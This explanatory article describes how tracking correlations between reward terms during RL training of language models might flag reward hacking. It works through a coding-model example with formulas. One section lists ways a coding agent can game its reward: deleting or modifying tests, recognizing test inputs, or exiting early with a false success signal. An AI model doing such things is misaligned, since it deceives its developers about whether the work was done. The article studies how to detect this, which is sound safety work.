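# Tracking correlations between reward terms while a policy is trained

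## Rewards with several terms and how a policy can exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for picking the next action based on what has happened so far. The policy is now usually a neural network, and an action might be the next word of an answer or the next command to a robot's motors. A reward function scores each attempt, and training shifts the policy towards attempts with higher scores. In many current training runs, the score is a sum of several terms. For example, one term may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it follows a required layout, and a third how short it is.

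The parts of a reward rarely vary independently. If long answers are correct more often than short ones, correctness and brevity are negatively correlated, and that correlation can change as training changes what the policy does. Tracking the correlation takes little compute because the training run already logs the scores. It could therefore serve as an alarm, since a sudden change might mean that the policy has begun to earn one part of its reward in a way nobody intended. No published study appears to have tested such an alarm directly, so the evidence for it is indirect. Some of that evidence concerns correlations between parts of a reward, some concerns the correlation between the whole reward and what its designers want, and some is less closely related than either.

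### The training loop

Policy optimization repeats a loop. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, each a complete attempt, such as one answer to a prompt or one episode in a simulator. A program scores every rollout. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely, and the adjusted policy produces the next batch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a production coding model from the software company Cursor, describes the same cycle: sample a problem, simulate a group of rollouts with different solutions, and update the model according to how good the solutions were.

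The policy generates its own training data, so the scores in a batch reflect the policy at that step. Any statistic computed from those scores, such as an average, a spread or a correlation, can change as the policy changes.

### Why rewards have several terms

A single score rarely covers everything the designers want. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the sum of two equally weighted rewards: an accuracy reward for matching a known solution or writing code that passes its tests, and a format reward for placing the reasoning inside designated tags. The model mixed languages in its reasoning, so for its successor DeepSeek added a third reward, the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance.

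Cursor's reward grew in a similar way. It covers correctness, coding style and communication, and it penalizes length and poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Staff added more rewards during training when they noticed odd habits in the model, such as writing long chains of thought in code comments. Another code-generation project, *COBALT* (2026), sums scores for correctness, improvement over earlier attempts and format.

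Each separately computed score is a reward term. The total score, which is the number that training pushes up, is usually a weighted sum of them:

total score = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + … + wₙ × termₙ

Engineers normally fix the weights in advance, as *SAW* (2026) notes. But weights are a poor way to set priorities when some terms are much easier to satisfy than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one term for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). In a run with equal weights, the length term reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. For a larger model, cutting the length term's weight to three quarters or a half barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Overruns clearly increased only when the weight was cut to a quarter. An alternative is a gated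 term, which rewards brevity only if the answer is also correct. Gating links the two terms by construction, which makes their correlation harder to interpret.

### A running example

Suppose a company trains a coding model. Each prompt asks for a small program and each rollout is one program. The reward has three terms:

- **Tests:** the fraction of automated test cases that the program passes.
- **Format:** 1 if the answer follows the required layout, 0 otherwise.
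- **Brevity:** a score from 0 to 1, higher for shorter answers.

The weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.5. Human reviewers also read a sample of the programs and grade the quality of the code. The company logs their grades but leaves them out of the total score, so they serve as a held-out measure that training does not optimize. Reviewers are slow and expensive, so few rollouts are graded and the grades arrive late. A warning that needed only the three logged terms would therefore be useful.

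This setup resembles real ones. Liu and colleagues trained a coding model with rewards for pass rate, length and avoiding crashes, and Cursor evaluates code quality in a separate benchmark. The figures below are invented and represent six rollouts of one prompt early in training.

| Rollout | Tests | Format | Brevity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
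| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| F | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

### From scores to updates

A total score of 1.15 is hard to use without an expected score to compare it with. The advantage is the total score minus the expected score. Training makes the actions in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) highlights two widely used algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

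*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO commonly trains a second network, the value function, to predict the score. It also makes several passes over each batch, which could change the policy too much. To prevent this, it compares each action's new probability with its old one and limits the incentive to change it. With the limit at 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as probable.

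Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit and drops the second network, typically a model about as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation:

advantage = (total score − group average) / group standard deviation

In the table, the average total is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Rollout A gets an advantage of +1.64, C gets +0.55, D gets −0.55 and F gets −1.64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in effect, the model's answers become more like those that scored well and less like the rest.

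Rollouts B and E both get exactly zero. B passes more tests and E is shorter, but the update treats them alike because it uses only the sum of the terms. The division can also erase differences between sums. Liu and colleagues point out that with two rollouts and two yes-or-no terms, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Cursor leaves out the division for another reason. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, dividing hugely magnifies small differences in behavior. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds little consensus on such choices, even among developers of the leading open models.

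### Reward hacking

The total score in the running example is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimizes. The true reward is the outcome the company wants, roughly working code that another programmer could maintain. Passing tests only approximates this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways for a coding agent to collect the reward without doing the work: modifying or deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or exiting early with a signal that reports success. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to serve it. Honest mistakes are not reward hacking. A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply be wrong, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not treat that pattern alone as evidence of hacking.

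Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea formal. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. Take a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, yet the owner would value these results at 1 and 2. The researchers proved that if the policy may be any rule, including rules that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot tell an engineer whether a particular run will go wrong. (Other researchers define reward hacking by a correlation between proxy and true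 reward that breaks down under optimization.)

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes together with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards unusual outputs, where the proxy is unreliable and superficial features dominate the score. For example, when DeepSeek trained with a learned model that scored answers for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

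A held-out measure exposed that problem. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder case, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation result collapsed and no training metric spiked; OpenAI first checked after users complained about the model's manner. It eventually traced the habit to one reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When auditors compared outputs for the same problem, this signal tended to score those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

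"Reward hacking" is a little too strong a term for this, since the harm was small and the signal was arguably meant to encourage playful metaphors. The auditors' method is more interesting here. They found the cause by looking at how a reward varied with a feature of the output across answers to the same problem, rather than at an average. But that feature was a word, and the DeepSeek case concerns a proxy and a held-out measure, so neither case is evidence about the correlation between two reward terms.

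### Covariance and correlation by hand

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together. To compute it, we subtract each term's average from its value in each rollout, multiply the two deviations, and average the products across rollouts. The table below shows this calculation for tests and brevity. The first pair of brevity columns uses the six early rollouts, and the second pair uses six rollouts of the same prompt from much later in training. The later rollouts have the same six test scores and the same six brevity scores, paired differently, so any difference in covariance comes from the pairing.

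| Rollout | Tests deviation | Brevity deviation, early | Product, early | Brevity deviation, late | Product, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| D | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.02 |
| E | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.08 | −0.2 | +0.08 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.12 |

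The early covariance is −0.20 / 6, or about −0.033. It is negative because the programs that passed more tests tended to be longer. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the units. If brevity were scored from 0 to 100, the covariance would be a hundred times larger. (Many statistics packages divide by 5 instead of 6 to correct for the small sample.) Lu and Jiang (2026) show in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that the sign of a term's covariance with the total score determines whether a small update raises or lowers that term.

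Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the product of the two terms' standard deviations. The result always lies between −1 and 1. A standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation. For tests, the squared deviations sum to 0.36, which gives √(0.36 / 6) ≈ 0.245. For brevity, they sum to 0.16, which gives √(0.16 / 6) ≈ 0.163. Their product is 0.04, so the early correlation is −0.033 / 0.04, or about −0.83. The late covariance is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02, so the late correlation is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.50. Format's correlation with any other term is undefined in the early batch because every rollout scores 1 on format, so its standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

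Six rollouts are far too few for a reliable estimate, and in a real run the averages would also change. But the two batches would look identical on a chart of averages, with 0.6 for tests, 0.5 for brevity and, if format is still perfect, 1.05 for the total score. A single term's average can also look fine when there is a problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the average length score stayed almost perfect while the length of the longest response in each batch began to rise steeply after about 400 steps.

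In the early batch, the program that passed every test was among the longest, but in the later batch it was among the shortest. The policy may have learned to write compact, correct programs, which is what the brevity term was for. Or it may have learned to recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs, which takes only a few lines and passes every test but is worthless to a user. The human reviewers would see the difference at once, but only if their sample included that program. In both cases, the averages of all three terms can look healthy while the relationship between the terms shifts. Can that shift serve as a warning sign?

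## Choosing what to log and which correlation to compute

The two batches in the running example have the same averages, so an engineer needs each rollout's score on each term to see the shift between them. The engineer also has to decide which rollouts to compare, because the same scores can give a strongly positive or strongly negative correlation depending on that choice.

### One row per rollout

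The simplest record is a table with one row per rollout, containing the training step, a prompt identifier, the value of every term and the total score. This takes little storage. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on a seven-term reward, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Each step of such a run would fill 512 rows, with 3,584 term values in total.

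The trainer can only record reward terms that it receives separately. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues (2026) describe an easy mistake, in which an engineer wraps all the reward functions in one function that returns their weighted sum. Training runs without an error, but the trainer receives a single column of scores. They warn that this makes comparisons between multi-reward algorithms meaningless, since every algorithm then runs as if there were one reward. It also rules out monitoring correlations, which require at least two columns. They recommend checking that the reward table has one column per term.

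The contents of the columns are worth checking too. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' early mathematics runs, the format term tested for JSON, which the answers were not supposed to use. Every rollout scored zero on that term for the whole run.

A team should log each reward term before applying weights or gates. A fixed positive weight changes covariances but not correlations, and the team may adjust its weights halfway through a run. Gates distort the data more than weights do. Suppose the company in the running example gives credit for brevity only to programs that pass at least half of the tests. Of the six early rollouts, only F fails this condition, so its brevity score drops from 0.7 to 0. The correlation between tests and brevity then goes from −0.83 to +0.25, although the programs are the same.

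Gates had a large effect in Olaleye and colleagues' main experiments, which trained a small language model to call software tools. The format and length rewards were zero unless the accuracy score was positive. Over 500 steps, the running estimate of the correlation between format and length averaged 0.80 and peaked at 1.00. The researchers attribute the correlations they measured mainly to this shared gate. These results are direct evidence about correlations between reward terms, but they mostly reflect how the team defined the terms.

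A gate can also depend on something that is not a reward term. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image captions, sets the score for language quality to zero unless the caption is between half and twice the length of a reference caption. A logged zero could therefore mean bad writing or the wrong length. Logging the ungated score and the length ratio distinguishes the two cases.

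Each row should also include any held-out measure available for that rollout, such as a reviewer's grade, so that the engineer can later correlate each term with it. The reward terms alone can be misleading. With three or four terms, Olaleye and colleagues' method earned more weighted training reward than its closest competitor in all ten paired runs, but its accuracy on held-out problems was no better with three terms and about 0.03 lower with four.

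A term that does not vary has no defined correlation with any other term, so the log should mark the value as missing. Hu and colleagues and Olaleye and colleagues substitute zero, which is reasonable inside a training algorithm but misleading on a chart. In Olaleye and colleagues' version, one constant term sets the correlation of every pair to zero for that batch. An alarm based on those values would signal a sudden loss of correlation whenever an easy term saturated.

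### Within a prompt, across a batch or over time

The within-prompt correlation compares rollouts of the same prompt, while the pooled correlation compares all rollouts in a batch. They can have opposite signs. Here are nine invented rollouts from three prompts of different difficulty:

| Prompt | Tests | Brevity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −1 |
| Medium | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −1 |
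| Hard | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1 |
| All nine rollouts | average 0.6 | average 0.5 | +0.80 |

For every prompt, the longer programs pass more tests. Across prompts the pattern reverses, because easy problems have short solutions that usually work and hard problems have long solutions that often fail. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

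pooled covariance = average within-prompt covariance + covariance of the prompt averages

In the table, this is −0.007 + 0.060 = 0.053. The second part depends heavily on which prompts are in the batch. If the next batch contained only medium prompts, the pooled correlation would drop from +0.80 to −1 without any change in the policy. An alarm on the pooled correlation would therefore go off when the data loader switched to a different kind of problem.

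The within-prompt correlation is the better default for GRPO, which subtracts the group average and so learns only from differences between rollouts of the same prompt. The argument is weaker for algorithms that normalize scores over the whole batch, as Olaleye and colleagues' does, because rollouts of easy prompts then tend to get positive advantages, and differences between prompts also affect the update. Olaleye and colleagues published pooled correlations and did not log the within-prompt ones.

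A correlation computed from a group of four or eight rollouts is very noisy. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average on each reward term from its rollouts' scores, then compute a single correlation from all the deviations in the batch. For the nine rollouts above, this gives −1, as it should. Prompts with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the result, which seems acceptable if the aim is to follow the differences that drive training.

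A third option is to correlate the terms' averages over training steps. Dashboards show these averages, but their correlation gives almost no information about how the terms vary across rollouts. Suppose the policy reached the scores of the six early rollouts in the running example over four steps, with every test and brevity score rising by 0.05 at each step. The average for tests goes 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and the average for brevity goes 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, so the two series have a correlation of +1. The within-prompt correlation is −0.83 at every step, because adding the same amount to every rollout's score leaves the deviations unchanged.

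Most quantities in a training run trend up or down, so almost any two of them will correlate over time. Olaleye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between their running estimate of the accuracy–format correlation and their method's lead over its competitor. They declined to interpret it because both series trended during training.

Robot training has no prompts in the usual sense, but the terrain or starting position can play the same role. Episode length is another confounder, because simulators often compute each term at every time step and sum the values over the episode. A robot that falls after two seconds collects less of every positive term than one that walks for twenty, so the sums tend to correlate positively whatever the terms measure. Dividing each sum by the episode's length removes most of this effect, and logging the length also helps.

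### Covariance with the total score

Lu and Jiang showed that the sign of a term's covariance with the total score determines whether a small update raises or lowers that term. The correlation between two terms does not show which way either will move, so the covariance is more useful for this purpose.

In the early batch of the running example, brevity's covariance with the total has two parts. Its covariance with tests contributes −0.033, and its own variance, multiplied by its weight of 0.5, contributes +0.013. The sum is −0.020, so the update makes programs longer even though brevity has a positive weight in the reward. In the late batch, the sum is 0.020 + 0.013 = +0.033, so the update makes programs shorter.

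If the company raised the weight on brevity above 1.25, the early covariance would turn positive, but the correlation between tests and brevity would stay at −0.83. This is because the covariance depends on the company's choice of weights as well as the policy's behavior. The correlation is therefore a better basis for an alarm about behavior, though the covariance is better for predicting what the next update will do to a term. An engineer who has kept the raw scores can compute both.

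### The angle between gradients

Another way to compare two terms is to compute the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A term's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the term's average fastest. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers say that two gradients conflict when the cosine is negative, because a small step along one gradient lowers the other term's average.

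The cosine between two terms' gradients is related to the correlation between their scores. For rollouts of one prompt, each term's estimated gradient is a weighted sum of directions, one per rollout, each of which makes its rollout more probable. The weight is the rollout's score on that term minus the average score. If the directions were all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would equal the correlation. The two numbers differ because real rollouts of the same prompt share many words, and a change to the network affects all of them at once. A policy may be able to improve two terms through one common change even when their scores in the batch are uncorrelated.

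In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) logged this angle while training a four-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps on two terms, helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored by a separate learned model. Their method computes one gradient per term. When the gradients agree, it partly evens out their sizes before adding them. When they conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. They compared the full method with versions that leave out one or both of these steps.

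| Update rule | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflicts, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% |
| Without conflict handling | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% |
| Without evening out | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | none |
| Plain sum of gradients | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | none |

The cosine fell in all four versions, but conflicts appeared only in the last third of training and only in the two versions that even out agreeing gradients. Those versions also reached higher rewards on both terms, so the conflicts may come from the update rule, or from the policy having moved so far that further gains in helpfulness reduced harmlessness somewhat. In the full method, almost a fifth of the updates conflicted while the average cosine was still positive, so the conflicts would not have been visible if only averages had been logged.

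The averages of the two terms would not have shown them either. Around steps 60 to 80, when agreement between the gradients was weakening, helpfulness was still rising and harmlessness was reaching a higher level.

It is unclear whether the late drop was a sign of gaming. The full method had the best scores on new prompts, which suggests that it was not, but the same two learned models produced those scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit them would also have scored well. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about correlation drift, because it concerns gradients and Fang and colleagues did not report the correlation between the two terms.

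Gradients also take much more compute to track. In Fang and colleagues' mathematics run, computing the advantages took 2.4 seconds per step, while updating the policy, which includes computing the separate gradients, took 474 seconds. A correlation needs about the same kind of arithmetic as an advantage, so it makes sense to compute correlations at every step and check gradient angles only occasionally.

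### How GRPO and GDPO respond to correlations

GRPO reacts to correlations between terms whether or not anyone logs them. It divides by the standard deviation of the total score, and Hu and colleagues point out what that contains. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the pairwise covariances, including each term's covariance with itself, which is its variance. For two weighted terms:

variance of total = variance of term 1 + variance of term 2 + 2 × covariance of terms 1 and 2

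In the early batch of the running example, the variance of the total reward is 0.060 + 0.007 − 0.033 = 0.033, so the standard deviation is 0.18. The format term is constant and contributes nothing. In the late batch, the variance is 0.060 + 0.007 + 0.020 = 0.087, and the standard deviation is 0.29. A rollout whose total is 0.3 above average therefore gets an advantage of 1.64 in the early batch but only 1.02 in the late one. If the variances of the individual terms stay the same, this advantage shrinks as the covariance between terms rises.

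This works as an alarm here because the two terms have similar scales, and trainers often log the standard deviation of the total already. It would fail in an example from Hu and colleagues with four rollouts and three terms. The first two terms have a correlation of 0.98, while the third is only weakly correlated with either, at 0.11. But the third term varies much more, with a variance of 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or about 91%. If the first two terms became uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total would change by only about 1%.

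Their algorithm, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so a term's scale no longer determines its influence there. This changes the size of each prompt's update but not its direction. A coding model with seven billion parameters solved 24.1% of unseen LeetCode problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% under GRPO. The result doesn't show whether correlations can detect reward hacking, but it does show that a trainer can compute within-prompt correlations at every step of a real run.

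Liu and colleagues' GDPO removes differences of scale before adding the reward terms. It normalizes each term separately across the rollouts for a prompt, sums the normalized terms with their weights, and then normalizes the result across the batch. Before that last step, two rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, while two with totals of 0 and 2 get −1.41 and +1.41, whereas GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages.

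Correlations still matter under GDPO because they change how much each prompt influences the update. GRPO gives every prompt's advantages the same spread. GDPO gives a wider spread to a prompt on which the terms rise and fall together than to one on which they move in opposite directions, because the normalized terms add up instead of cancelling. With the weights of the running example, the spread before the last step would be about 0.65 for the early batch and 1.32 for the late one. If both kinds of prompt were in the same training batch, those like the late batch's would have about twice the influence on the update. By the same arithmetic, if a policy found a trick for scoring well on two terms at once, the prompts where the trick worked only some of the time would gain influence.

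Correlation, like separate normalization, has the drawback of treating tiny differences like large ones. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the length term varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among rollouts that passed the gate. GDPO scales such differences up to the size of large ones whenever all of a prompt's rollouts pass. A correlation computed from such small differences can be close to 1 or −1 and still mean very little, so each correlation should be logged with the standard deviations of its two terms.

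### What training libraries log by default

The common libraries log the averages and spreads of rewards. For GRPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average of each reward function, the average total reward and the average standard deviation of the total within groups. Swift, another library for training language models, also logs the standard deviation of each reward function and the share of samples in groups where every sample gets the same reward.

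Some metrics are meant to detect saturation. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), which covers diffusion models for image generation, includes the average spread of reward within groups and the proportion of groups with no spread. It describes a decline in the average spread as an early warning, typically visible before the proportion of groups with no spread jumps. This decline warns of a lost training signal rather than gaming.

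For training in simulators, RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists reward, return, episode length and success rate, and recommends success rate as the truest measure of performance. These metrics describe the task as a whole and do not break the reward into terms.

None of these libraries appears to log correlations between reward terms by default, so a team that wants them will probably have to write the code. With two terms, the variance formula above can be rearranged to give the correlation, but only if the standard deviations of the terms and the total are computed in the same way. Swift computes each term's standard deviation across all completions and the total's within groups. For the nine rollouts in the table, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the rearranged formula therefore gives a correlation of about −1.2, which is impossible. With three or more terms, even consistent standard deviations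 would give only the sum of the covariances, not the covariance of each pair.

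## Why correlations change as a policy learns

A short calculation shows how a term's covariance with the total score is linked to the term's next movement. Extending the calculation one step shows which way the covariance between two terms will move. For most kinds of reward term, it predicts some drift even if the policy learns exactly what its designers intended.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang start from an idealized update. For a given prompt, the policy gives each possible answer with some probability. The update looks for new probabilities that raise the average total score, and it pays a penalty for moving far from the old ones. The best solution is

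new probability = old probability × exp(η × total score) / Z

where η (eta) is the step size and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

For a small step, exp(η × total) is about 1 + η × total, and Z is about 1 + η × average total. Dividing one by the other gives

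new probability ≈ old probability × (1 + η × (total − average total))

To get the new average of a reward term, multiply each answer's score on the term by its new probability and add up the results. The 1 in the bracket returns the old average. The rest is η times the average of term × (total − average total), which is the covariance of the term with the total. So

change in a term's average ≈ η × covariance of the term with the total score

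With many prompts, the right-hand side uses the within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts.

To test the law, suppose the six early rollouts of the running example are the only programs the policy can write, each with probability 1/6. The covariance with the total is +0.043 for tests and −0.020 for brevity. With η = 1, the law predicts that the average tests score will rise from 0.600 to 0.643 and the average brevity score will fall from 0.500 to 0.480. An exact reweighting of the six programs gives the same averages to three decimals.

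*Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a paper on tilting a model towards a mixture of surrogate rewards, proves that even for larger steps, the gain in a reward exactly equals its covariance with the factor by which the update multiplies each outcome's probability.

The total score's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so this update raises the average total whenever the rollouts differ in total score, though it can lower the average of an individual term. *BRAT* (2026), on the post-training of language models, shows that the whole gain in the average total exactly equals the variance accumulated over training.

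### A policy with two answers

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that can give only two answers, one good and one bad according to a particular term. Suppose that term is tests. The good program passes every test and scores 0.3 for brevity, while the bad one passes 80% of the tests and scores 0.9 for brevity. Both follow the layout. Their totals are 1.35 and 1.45, so the program that does worse on tests gets the higher total.

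If p is the probability of the bad program, each update adds η × (1.45 − 1.35) to the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The covariance of tests with the total has a simple form:

covariance = p × (1 − p) × (difference in tests) × (difference in total) = p × (1 − p) × 0.2 × (−0.1)

With η = 1, the run goes like this:

| Updates | Probability of the bad program | Average tests | Covariance of tests with total |
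|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.900 | −0.0050 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.824 | −0.0021 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.804 | −0.0004 |

The covariance is negative throughout, which is the correct sign, since training is lowering the term. But it moves toward zero as the term falls, because the policy's outputs become less varied. A covariance near zero late in a run may mean only that the term has already fallen most of the way.

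The correlation between tests and brevity would not reveal that the policy switches almost entirely to the worse program. It is exactly −1 at every step, because two points always lie on a straight line.

### Why the sign can flip

When there are more than two kinds of answer, a reward term's covariance with the total reward can change sign during training, because it depends partly on the term's covariances with the other terms, which change as the policy's behavior changes.

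Suppose the company's policy writes a seventh kind of program, G, in 1% of its attempts. G passes every test and scores 0.9 for brevity, for a total of 1.65. The other 99% of attempts are split evenly among the six early programs. The table below applies exact exponential tilting to this mixture. Step sizes add across updates, so ten updates with η = 0.5 have the same effect as one with η = 5.

| Accumulated η | Share of G | Average tests | Average brevity | Covariance of brevity with total | Correlation of tests and brevity |
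|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.017 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.46 | +0.008 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.96 | 0.62 | +0.045 | +0.10 |
| 15 | 84% | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.025 | +0.14 |

At first, program A's share grows the most, and average brevity falls because A is correct but long. Then G's share grows the most, and average brevity rises. The reward and each program's scores stay the same throughout. The correlation moves from strongly negative to slightly positive only because some programs become more common than others.

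The table would be the same whether G is a genuine solution or a trick that recognizes the tests, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the policy is gaming the reward. G would also be hard to detect early on, because when it makes up 1% of rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight would contain no example of it.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) concludes that if each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round starts from there, the tilt grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper links this growth to increasingly narrow policies and potential reward hacking.

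### Clipping and real parameter updates

Real training changes a network's parameters rather than editing the probabilities directly. Lu and Jiang show that the law still holds for small steps in one simple case, where the policy has a separate parameter for every possible answer and the update is a natural gradient step, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. An ordinary gradient step on the same policy multiplies each answer's contribution to the covariance by that answer's probability, so common answers count for more than the law implies. Language models are even further from the simple case because their answers share parameters.

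This version of the law depends on the weight that the algorithm puts on each rollout. GRPO uses the advantage as the weight, which effectively divides each prompt's covariance by the standard deviation of the total. For example, if one prompt resembles the early batch of the running example and another resembles the late batch, brevity's covariances with the total are −0.020 and +0.033, which average +0.007. After GRPO's division, they become −0.110 and +0.113 and almost cancel. A team that wants to predict GRPO's updates should therefore compute covariances with the advantage.

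Clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit changes in probability, removes some rollouts' contributions from the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove that if the removed part is small compared with the margin of improvement, a small enough natural gradient step will not lower a reward term that the unclipped update would raise. The removed part is largest when many probabilities have moved outside the permitted range, especially for rollouts with large advantages. Clipping has no effect if the trainer uses each batch for a single update, as Olaleye and colleagues did, because no probability has moved yet.

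The experiments also suggest that clipping matters little. Lu and Jiang trained three small models on mathematics problems with ten algorithms each. One term fell well below its peak while another improved in 19 of the 30 runs without clipping and 21 of the 30 with it. Nearly all the cases in both sets came from the same two models. These counts measure only outcomes, not the sign of the covariance at each step.

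The sign of a term's covariance with the total was a good guide to how the term changed on one task but not on two others. On an instruction-following task, a helpfulness term based on word count had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts. It ended 0.04 below its starting value, which fits the law, while the term for following constraints gained 0.19. On a coding task, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, although its average covariance with the total was positive and almost no prompt had a negative one. On a summarization task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although only 2% of prompts had negative covariances.

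Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law describing only one update. That explanation seems incomplete, because if every update were small enough, positive covariances should add up to a rise over the whole run. Either the steps were too large, or shared parameters made the law inaccurate, or the test problems behaved differently from the training prompts. In any case, the covariance did not predict two real declines. These measurements relate a term to the total score, so they do not show how the correlation between two terms would have changed.

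### How the covariance itself moves

Lu and Jiang apply their law to the averages of reward terms. It applies equally to the average of anything else computed from a rollout, including the product of two terms. That is enough to derive how a covariance changes, although Lu and Jiang do not derive this in their paper.

Call the two terms X and Y and the total score S. *BRAT* gives the exact rate at which each answer's probability changes as η grows: the current probability times (S − average S). It follows that the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with S. The covariance of X and Y is

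Cov(X, Y) = average of XY − (average X) × (average Y)

Applying the rule to each average on the right gives

rate of change = Cov(XY, S) − (average Y) × Cov(X, S) − (average X) × Cov(Y, S)

Writing out the three covariances and collecting the pieces turns this into a single average:

rate of change of Cov(X, Y) = average of (X − average X) × (Y − average Y) × (S − average S)

This is the third joint central moment of the two terms and the total score. The product of the first two brackets is positive when a rollout is above average on both terms or below average on both. So the covariance rises if the terms agree mainly in high-scoring rollouts and disagree mainly in low-scoring ones, and falls if the pattern is reversed.

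In the early batch of the running example, only programs A and F contribute to the change in covariance. A gives 0.4 × (−0.2) × 0.3 = −0.024 and F gives (−0.4) × 0.2 × (−0.3) = +0.024, so they cancel and the covariance barely moves under a small step. Adding program G at 1% contributes about 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.001 per unit of η. This is tiny compared with a covariance of −0.031, but it grows with G's share, and by an accumulated η of 5 the covariance has risen to −0.014. A rare kind of rollout that does very well on both terms can therefore make the covariance drift slowly and then change fairly abruptly.

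The correlation also depends on the two standard deviations, which move too. If M(X, Y, S) stands for the third moment above, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation, then

rate of change of ρ = M(X, Y, S) / (σX σY) − (ρ / 2) × (M(X, X, S) / σX² + M(Y, Y, S) / σY²)

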